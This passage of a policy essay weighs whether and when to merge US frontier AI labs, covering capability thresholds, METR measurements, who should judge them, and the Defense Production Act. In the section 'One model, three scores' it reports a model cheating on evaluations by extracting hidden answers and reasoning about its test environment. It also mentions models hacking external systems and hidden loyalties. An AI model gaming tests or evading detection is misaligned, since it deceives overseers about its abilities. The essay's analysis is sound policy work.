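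Forethought's main objection to consolidation is that it concentrates power, and this objection gets stronger the longer consolidation is delayed. Sole control of a 2024 chatbot would have given a government very little power, but sole control of a superhuman system might let a small group take over permanently. With no rival project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice a "secret loyalty", a hidden bias in the AI towards its developers or a small faction. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several labs would be. Forethought suggests limiting the project to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would be easier after a long period of competition because those companies would already exist. But a later government could drop these limits,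 since they would be government policy.

A late merger therefore shortens the monopoly but doesn't avoid the years when it would be most dangerous. Whether one project is ever better than several depends largely on whether a coup or a catastrophe from misaligned AI seems more likely. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and worries more about a coup. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment much higher could accept the rest of Forethought's analysis and still want a merger.

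### The case for merging now

Forethought agrees with supporters of an early merger that if centralization is going to happen anyway, it is better to start pushing for a good version sooner. But it doesn't think centralization is inevitable. Rising costs might reduce the number of labs without leaving only one, since two projects can both be profitable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

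The practical reason to act early is that the labs become harder to merge every year. The Cairo Review notes that they already have ties to cloud providers, chip suppliers, energy companies, business customers and consumer platforms. Each new contract adds someone who could lose money in a takeover. In the notation above, K rises with capability, which makes the best time to consolidate earlier.

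The government also lacks practice. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says it doesn't have the well-resourced institutions it would need to keep up with automated AI research or coordinate a slowdown. The paper recommends a minimum of 184 staff and $84 million a year for CAISI. Running several merged labs would be a far larger job.

There may also be little time to learn. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would grow more than fivefold during a year-long merger. They put the American lead over China at about eight months, so a slow merger could use up the whole lead before the new project had made any decisions. A 2025 workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded that automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise".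 Officials might discover that a model had crossed the threshold only after it had helped to build its successor.

Supporters of waiting have a good answer to the concern that officials lack practice, because officials can get much of it without merging any labs. Fist and colleagues would place CAISI staff inside the labs and test ways of guarding model weights in a government facility. They also think tighter chip controls, better security and action against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs could extend the lead to more than two years, which would leave more time for a merger after the threshold. The concern about the labs' growing commercial ties is harder to answer, because private companies will keep signing contracts throughout the open period.

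Merging early also means accepting whoever is in office. One commenter on the Forethought post opposed any national project in the near future because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Waiting for a test score to trigger the merger doesn't solve this problem, because the pace of research then determines which president gets control of the merged project.

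### The case for never merging

Adam Thierer argued against any such takeover in a June 2026 article for the R Street Institute. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. If officials co-owned the labs, they would have to decide which companies to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing officials.

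Thierer supports this with the history of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that the industry's influence over it was so entrenched that only abolishing it would work. Thierer also fears for free speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he expects officials with a stake in an AI company to pressure it in a similar way over what its models tell people.

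Much of this is an argument for a long open period, which supporters of a threshold also want. Thierer was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that the administration had discussed taking stakes in them. Neither proposal depends on a model becoming dangerous. Thierer would address concerns about AI with broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, but he doesn't explain how those rules should handle a model that could help a few people kill millions. Markets improve through failures only if the failures are survivable. An airline that chooses a bad route loses money, but a lab that misjudges a dangerous model could harm people who never bought anything from it.

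His stronger reply is that officials would misuse the threshold. He points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage while appealing to "the public interest". Officials would have similar freedom under a test as loose as whether superintelligence "seems likely to arise", and less if Congress had approved a score in advance, although they could still argue about the test. The board in Thierer's airline example owned no airlines, so its failure counts at least as much against milder controls, such as licensing AI labs, as against government ownership.

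### What else could the threshold start?

Crossing a threshold could lead to something less drastic than a merger. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considered "pace" too vague and proposed a definition. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and researchers to other work, such as safety research, building society's defences against AI, or spreading the benefits of existing models.

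Under this plan, the invented lab Tern would have kept its staff and chips after its model crossed the threshold. Some of its researchers would have moved from building the next model to controlling the current one, or to finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Some of its chips would have served customers. The Institute for Progress argues that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as long as the most dangerous jumps in ability didn't come every day.

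Fist and colleagues give the detailed version in the sixth of their recommendations, published on the blog Noahpinion in August 2026. CAISI would write guidelines containing the risk thresholds, the required level of human oversight, and plans for moving people and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of these moves, which makes the plan easier to accept but also easier to ignore. A lab that moved half its researchers to safety work would lose ground to a rival that moved none, so the incentives would have to be large or apply to every lab at once.

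Fist and colleagues also point out that better defences could raise the level at which pacing becomes necessary. If software companies had already fixed most of the flaws a new model could find, a model with the same test score would be less dangerous. The right threshold for consolidation would shift in the same way. Congress might set a sensible score and find two years later that it was too low, because defences had improved, or too high, because attackers had found new uses for weaker models.

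A required slowdown would go further by limiting how fast every lab could develop more capable models. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs have shared safety standards. Voluntary restraint has the same weakness as voluntary reallocation, and *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of pacing, argues that competition and debt push the two leading companies to rush. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of defecting for domestic labs but not for foreign ones. An agreement with China would need ways to check how each country uses its chips, and Fist and colleagues report that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on such methods.

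Licensing would let the labs compete but require permission for each large step. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve the training of any significantly more capable model. The commenter with the urn thought rules this strict would amount to centralization, since one authority would decide who could train what. The Forethought author disagreed, because several organisations would still have powerful models of their own. This difference affects the risk of a coup, because the head of a national project might use a model to seize power, while a licensing office could only block one.

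No version removes the problem of power entirely. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, accepts that any deliberate path through dangerous AI progress requires some group of people to be able to choose it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues for preparing several options in *Import AI 468* (2026) and compares AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake. A government with several options could require reallocation at one threshold and licences at a higher one, and keep a merger for labs that refused to comply or couldn't protect their weights. It could also reverse the milder steps if it had set a threshold too low. Companies could return their researchers to their old work within weeks, but a merger couldn't be fully undone because the labs would already have shared their secrets.

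## How would anyone judge that the threshold had been crossed?

Someone has to measure a real model against the threshold, whether crossing it triggers a merger or a shift of researchers to safety work. The easiest things to measure, such as training compute, are poor guides to what a model can do. Measures more closely tied to the danger depend on how they are scored, and one scoring choice can change the result as much as a year and a half of AI progress.

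### Compute and company spending

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations has a precedent in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a problem with that threshold. OpenAI's o1 improved its performance by reasoning for longer before it answered, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. The invented lab Tern had a similar problem when CAISI got a higher score from its model by allowing more computing time per task, which would not have changed the model's training compute.

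Lawyers would also have to settle what counts as training. A lab may use one model to generate the data for the next, or restart a failed run from an earlier copy. It may use a model above the line to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think these questions are unanswerable, but labs could game any answer.

They are also wary of laws that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property. Experts disagree about which properties matter and how to detect them, and a model may acquire one in the middle of training, when testing is hardest. Such a law would also give labs a reason not to test for these properties.

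Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on the company instead of the model (lawyers call this "entity-based"). Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models do, and officials without technical training can follow a budget. A company might hide its spending by dividing it among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. A more serious weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies that spend well below the threshold.

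The $1 billion spending trigger was designed to decide which companies to regulate, and a government can't use it to decide when to merge them. A lab's budget can pass $1 billion years before its models are dangerous, and the American frontier labs are almost certainly past it already. The trigger could still help a government decide which companies to include. The 29 new start-ups that The Economist counted have raised less than $800 million each on average over two years, so only the richest could qualify. A consolidation law could use spending to choose the companies and a capability measure to choose the date.

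### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known capability measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to their success rates. A simple version of that curve is

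p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. To find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, set p to 0.8, which gives t = h / 4^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 10. A law that set a threshold of "40 hours" without a success rate would therefore be meaningless.

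This measure is attractive to a government because it has followed a fairly regular trend, which officials could use to estimate when a model would reach a given level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months.

But the hours come from an unusual kind of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score every task in the original set, that the models never have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and that they rarely have to economise on a limited resource. METR itself listed these differences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and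 finds that models can handle only far shorter tasks there. He also reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

These criticisms matter more for setting a threshold than for comparing models. A model with a longer horizon is probably better at software than one with a shorter horizon, even if the tasks are artificial. But a model could pass a threshold of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and still fail at much of what an engineer does in a month.

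METR has since tried to narrow the gap. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If the danger is AI that can run a research programme, tasks like these are more relevant than another long coding problem. But they need human graders, whose opinions a lab could challenge.

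### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three answers. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

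METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the results with these attempts counted as successes and with them excluded. The last column below compares each result with an invented threshold of 40 hours, one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Past 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
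| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Success | More than 270 hours | None stated | Yes |

Every row describes the same model, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If Congress had set a threshold of 40 hours and left the treatment of cheating to the testers, the testers would in effect have decided whether the government could act.

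The middle estimate looks like a compromise, but it is the least certain of the three. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that it most needed, and the top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Neither of the other methods is obviously right. Some of the tasks that Sol cheated on it could perhaps have solved honestly, so counting them all as failures may make it look weaker than it is. Counting them as successes credits it with skill at long engineering projects when it has shown skill at finding holes in a test. (That skill may itself be worrying, if the threshold is about hacking.)

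METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-run trend in AI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgement is probably sensible. The lowest score, 11.3 hours, supports it, since Transformer notes that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But METR weighed several kinds of evidence, which a government that had promised to act on a number could not have done.

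A law could reduce the problem by setting the scoring rule in advance. It might count cheating as failure and require the testers to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. It would also have to set the instructions, because METR believes their wording affects how often a model cheats. Even a careful rule relies on the model behaving the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so a model might recognise a test and behave differently.

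Longer tasks will help only for a while. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

### Dangerous skills and real incidents

Tests of dangerous skills come closer to measuring what officials fear. In a hacking test, an evaluator can build a copy of a company's network and watch whether the model breaks in, though the copy may lack the staff who would notice an attack on the real network. Biological skills are harder to test because nobody can responsibly ask a volunteer to make a pathogen with a model's help. Evaluators have to use exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks and then guess how far the results apply to making a real pathogen.

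Testing models one at a time can also miss dangers that arise when they are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a lab with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, while the two together could help someone build a weapon. They say dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel could pose a similar problem.

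In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level for hacking on its own danger scale. In early August, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. It began releasing Astra two days after the designation and reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI wrote the scale and made the finding itself. A government could use the label as its threshold, but it would have to specify the standard of proof. The threshold would have been crossed in August if the standard were "cannot rule out", but not until September if it were "has reached". The government would also be relying on OpenAI not to change the definition and to keep applying it to itself.

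Real incidents avoid some of these arguments because nobody has to extrapolate from a simulated network. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training earlier in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked external systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But evidence from an incident comes only after the harm. Whether an incident happens also depends on how well the lab contained its model, so a careless lab with a weaker model could have the first one.

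A lack of incidents is even harder to interpret. METR was reassured that OpenAI detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A plan that started a merger after a fixed number of reported incidents could therefore penalise the lab with the best monitoring and encourage others to monitor less.

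### How much of AI research does AI do?

Automated AI research may be the most important ability to watch, since it could make every other ability arrive sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of its own progress towards automating AI research. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. In August Claude was at AL4, called "leads", for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4 the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, the level at which AI does large pieces under close direction, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

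A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the steps in a project by a factor of s, and the remaining steps take as long as before. If each step has to wait for the last, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up only the steps that take 26% of a project's time, then even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of most of the other steps, the gain would be much larger. We can't tell from the 26% figure alone which case applies. Covering an earlier Anthropic post, the news site The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the new bottleneck at the company.

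Anthropic's formal threshold is the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds its own successors.) In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to check.

METR spent 11 weeks on the question and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the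 benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

A threshold of two falls within both the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. As with Sol, an analyst could defend reporting either that the company had crossed the line or that it hadn't. The result also depends on whether the threshold counts acceleration from all causes or only from AI. Progress from all causes was 1.9 times the old rate, which is nearly at the threshold. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI contributed 80% of the additional 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is further below the threshold.

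In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had said they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from her reading of her colleagues' report on the acceleration and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was judging from findings about the company's pace as of October, while Anthropic and METR were assessing the July models.

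Outsiders without METR's data would have had less reason to suspect a crossing. Zvi argues that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The steeper trend shows up only when the company's unreleased models are included. An official could not have worked it out by asking staff either. Users of the best internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the twofold change in the pace of progress.

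Anthropic had already relied on its staff's opinions in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. By then its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

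The November findings rest on much better evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but a government that ordered a merger on such evidence would have to ask courts and the public to trust it too, and only the judges could read the secret documents in private.

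### Setting the threshold early enough

Even a perfect measurement would come too late if officials set the threshold at the point where danger begins. They need time to confirm the result, issue orders and take control, and models keep improving meanwhile. If the measured level doubles every D months and the government needs L months to act, the level grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the delay. To take control before models become dangerous, officials have to divide by that factor:

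trigger level = danger level / 2^(L/D).

In a hypothetical example, the danger level is 160 hours on METR's scale, about a month of full-time work, and the government needs six months to get ready after the threshold is crossed. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in that time, so the threshold should be about 57 hours. It should be about 39 hours if the doubling time is 89 days, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave for the period since 2024, and about 87 hours if the doubling time is 207 days, close to the pace of METR's longer record.

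Nobody knows whether 160 hours is dangerous, and the formula assumes a steady trend. If officials chose 87 hours and the true doubling time was 89 days, models would reach about 360 hours, more than twice the assumed danger level, before the government could act. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up makes a mistake about the trend more likely, because an average of past years would overestimate the doubling time.

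Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest score is below all three trigger levels, the middle one is above only the first two, and the highest is above all three. An official would need to settle both the scoring rule and the trend before knowing whether to act.

The delay also begins when a model gains the ability, which may be months before officials learn of it. The Indian Express reports that one of Anthropic's internal models finished training in July, and it was still unreleased when METR published in November. If the government saw models only shortly before release, a four-month gap would turn a six-month delay into ten months. At a four-month doubling time, the threshold would then have to fall from 57 hours to 28. Testing models while labs are still using them internally would make a higher threshold safe, and it may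 be easier than making the government act faster.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Lowering the threshold makes it likelier that the government will act against a model that was never dangerous. How much of this risk to accept depends on what the alarm starts. Let p be the probability that a model really is dangerous, M the cost of failing to act when it is, and F the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

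p > F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act once the probability that a model is dangerous passes 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it should wait until that probability reaches 50%.

Weak evidence might justify guarding a model's weights for a month, because doing so unnecessarily would cause little harm. An unnecessary merger would do far more harm because officials couldn't fully undo it. An estimated 15% chance that the threshold had been crossed could therefore be enough to justify guarding the weights but far too low to justify merging the labs.

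Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose three labs each submit four harmless models a year, and the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Officials could require a second test by a different team before taking drastic action. If that test also had a 5% error rate, independent of the first, the annual chance would drop to about 3%. But both teams might make the same mistakes, and the second test would miss some dangerous models that the first had flagged, which would add to L.

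If the threshold uses several measures, merging the labs when any one of them is crossed would catch more dangers but produce more false alarms, while requiring all of them might mean the merger never happens. A reasonable middle course would be to require both a high score on a test of a dangerous ability and independent evidence that the ability matters outside the test, such as an incident or a clear rise in the pace of research.

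### Who should make the finding?

The lab that built a model is the best-informed judge of it, but it also has the most to lose from a finding that the threshold has been crossed. Any other judge would have less access or expertise, and a different interest in the outcome.

| Decider | Access | Expertise | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Full, including unreleased models | Highest | Could lose its independence |
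| CAISI | What labs agree to show it | Good, but with few staff | No profit at stake, but part of an administration that may have a view |
| An intelligence agency | Good on foreign labs, less certain on American ones | Strong on hacking, weaker on AI research | May want the model for itself |
| A board of outside experts | Whatever the law or the labs allow | Potentially high | Members may have ties to labs or to a cause |
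| The president | Agency reports | Depends on advisers | Would gain power over the merged project |
| Congress | Hearings and reports | Low, apart from staff | Divided, and slow to act |

Labs have been willing to report unwelcome results, as OpenAI did with Astra. But OpenAI wasn't facing a merger when it reported that result, and a lab that expected one would have more reason to keep its scores low.

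METR's work is the closest thing to a board of outside experts, and its terms show how much access matters. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary, which was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. For OpenAI's Sol, the company's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and produced a much more useful report, but the company still controlled what the public could read. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. A legal right to the same access would be better, because a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily.

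An intelligence agency could help find out whether a Chinese lab had crossed the threshold, but it would be a poor sole judge of an American lab, because some officials would see a model that can break into foreign networks as a danger and others would see it as a tool. The president has a similar conflict, as well as political motives. Ghaffary reports that when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". A different president might exaggerate the same fears to gain control of the labs, and either could change the judgment without any new measurement.

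Congress is too slow to judge each model, but it could vote in advance on a test, its scoring rule and the standard of proof. CAISI could then run the test with a legal right of access, and a board of outside experts could review the raw results, including those that labs want to keep secret. A named official would then only have to declare what the results show, but would need a deadline for doing so. In the Tern example, the Secretary of Commerce took nine days to decide. If the law let the Secretary wait indefinitely, L would have no upper limit, so no threshold would be low enough.

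## Does the Defense Production Act give a president this power?

After a model is declared to have crossed the danger threshold, someone still has to give orders that the labs must obey. Congress has passed no law on consolidating the labs, so a president who needed to act quickly would look for an existing one. The usual suggestion is the Defense Production Act, which gives the president a strong power to buy from the labs and a disputed power to move computing capacity between them, but hardly any way to merge them.

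### The wording of the Act

Most of the Act's compulsory powers come from section 4511(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract ahead of any other contract. To secure that priority, the president can also make any company capable of the work accept the contract. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

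Suppose the army wants to use a model made by Tern, an invented lab. Priority puts the army's order ahead of one that a bank placed earlier. Compelled acceptance stops Tern from refusing the army's order. Allocation goes further, because an official could tell Tern's cloud company which customers can use its chips, even if the army isn't one of them.

The priority power excludes employment contracts. A president could order Tern to deliver a service but couldn't use that power to make its researchers stay and provide it. This is a serious gap because much of a lab's value comes from the judgement of a few specialists.

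The president must also make two findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting normal civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on general civilian distribution, so an order that puts one army contract first doesn't need them.

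Neither part of that finding is about danger, so a plan that relied on the Act would need a finding about supply as well as a test showing that a model was dangerous. If CAISI showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the president would still need evidence that defence projects were short of chips. That evidence may well exist.

The Act's "national defense" requirement is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. President Trump made the civilian-market finding in 2020 for medical supplies and then for meat and poultry, and President Biden made it in 2022 for the ingredients of infant formula. Biden reasoned that the formula supply chain was critical infrastructure and that national defense includes public health. If a president can apply the term that broadly, it can probably also cover a model that finds unknown flaws in military software.

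Title II of the Act once let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, the year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the steel mills he had seized. Also in 1953, Congress kept the allocation power for defence production but mostly ended its use in the civilian market. Titles I, III and VII survive. Title III covers loans and purchases, and Title VII is a collection of other powers.

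Anyone who wilfully breaks a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Congress hasn't changed the fine since 1950. It would be trivial for a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, but the prison sentence would matter to the lab's executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's rule in the eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies*.

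In 2023, Biden used Title VII of the Act, which lets the president gather information, to make AI developers report on their training, model weights and red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, recalls that Republicans called even these reporting requirements overreach. Trump has since rescinded the order, but a later president could issue a similar one to watch the labs while they compete. Violating Title VII's information requirements carries the same maximum penalties as violating Title I. Under the U.S. Code, confidential material gathered this way is protected unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

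### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to go much further. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had originally accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

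On Tuesday, 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to agree. Hegseth said the government would otherwise use the Defense Production Act to get the technology on its own terms.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the next day. He thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that how far it reached depended on what the government demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same Claude as everyone else, only sooner, the law clearly allowed it to demand that. The government regularly uses priority orders to buy things for defence, including software.

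Rozenshtein thought the government would most likely demand Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, since the weights and abilities would be the same. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service, and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. But the president can also allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary, and Rozenshtein thought that wording gave the government a slightly stronger argument. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer he quoted, thought neither side was certain to win.

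Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could respond that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But Apple had an easier case than Anthropic would, since the FBI relied on a general procedural law with no power to compel production. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled question about free speech, if choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision.

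Both demands involve a dispute over whether the Act lets the government make a company accept a contract for something it doesn't ordinarily supply. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, think it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein quotes, disagrees. He argues that if Congress had wanted to give the president that power, it should have put it clearly in the law. The Commerce rules partly support him, because by default they let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.

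The major questions doctrine also favours the narrower reading. Under this doctrine, courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein doesn't think it would defeat every order under the Act, because Congress plainly authorized some compulsion. But the further an order goes beyond demanding priority for an existing product, the stronger the company's argument under the doctrine becomes.

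The threat could also work without a court's approval. Baker observes that a possible legal power is sometimes enough for the government to get results through consultation. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

### From compulsion to exclusion

Anthropic still refused, and the government turned to a different law. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they meant to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

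The order originally threatened would have treated Claude as essential to the national defense, whereas the designation treated it as too risky to keep. Rozenshtein had pointed out this contradiction in February. Anthropic has said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Hegseth had made a parallel designation under another statute, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. The judge held that this statute required an "adversary" engaged in sabotage or subversion, which didn't describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

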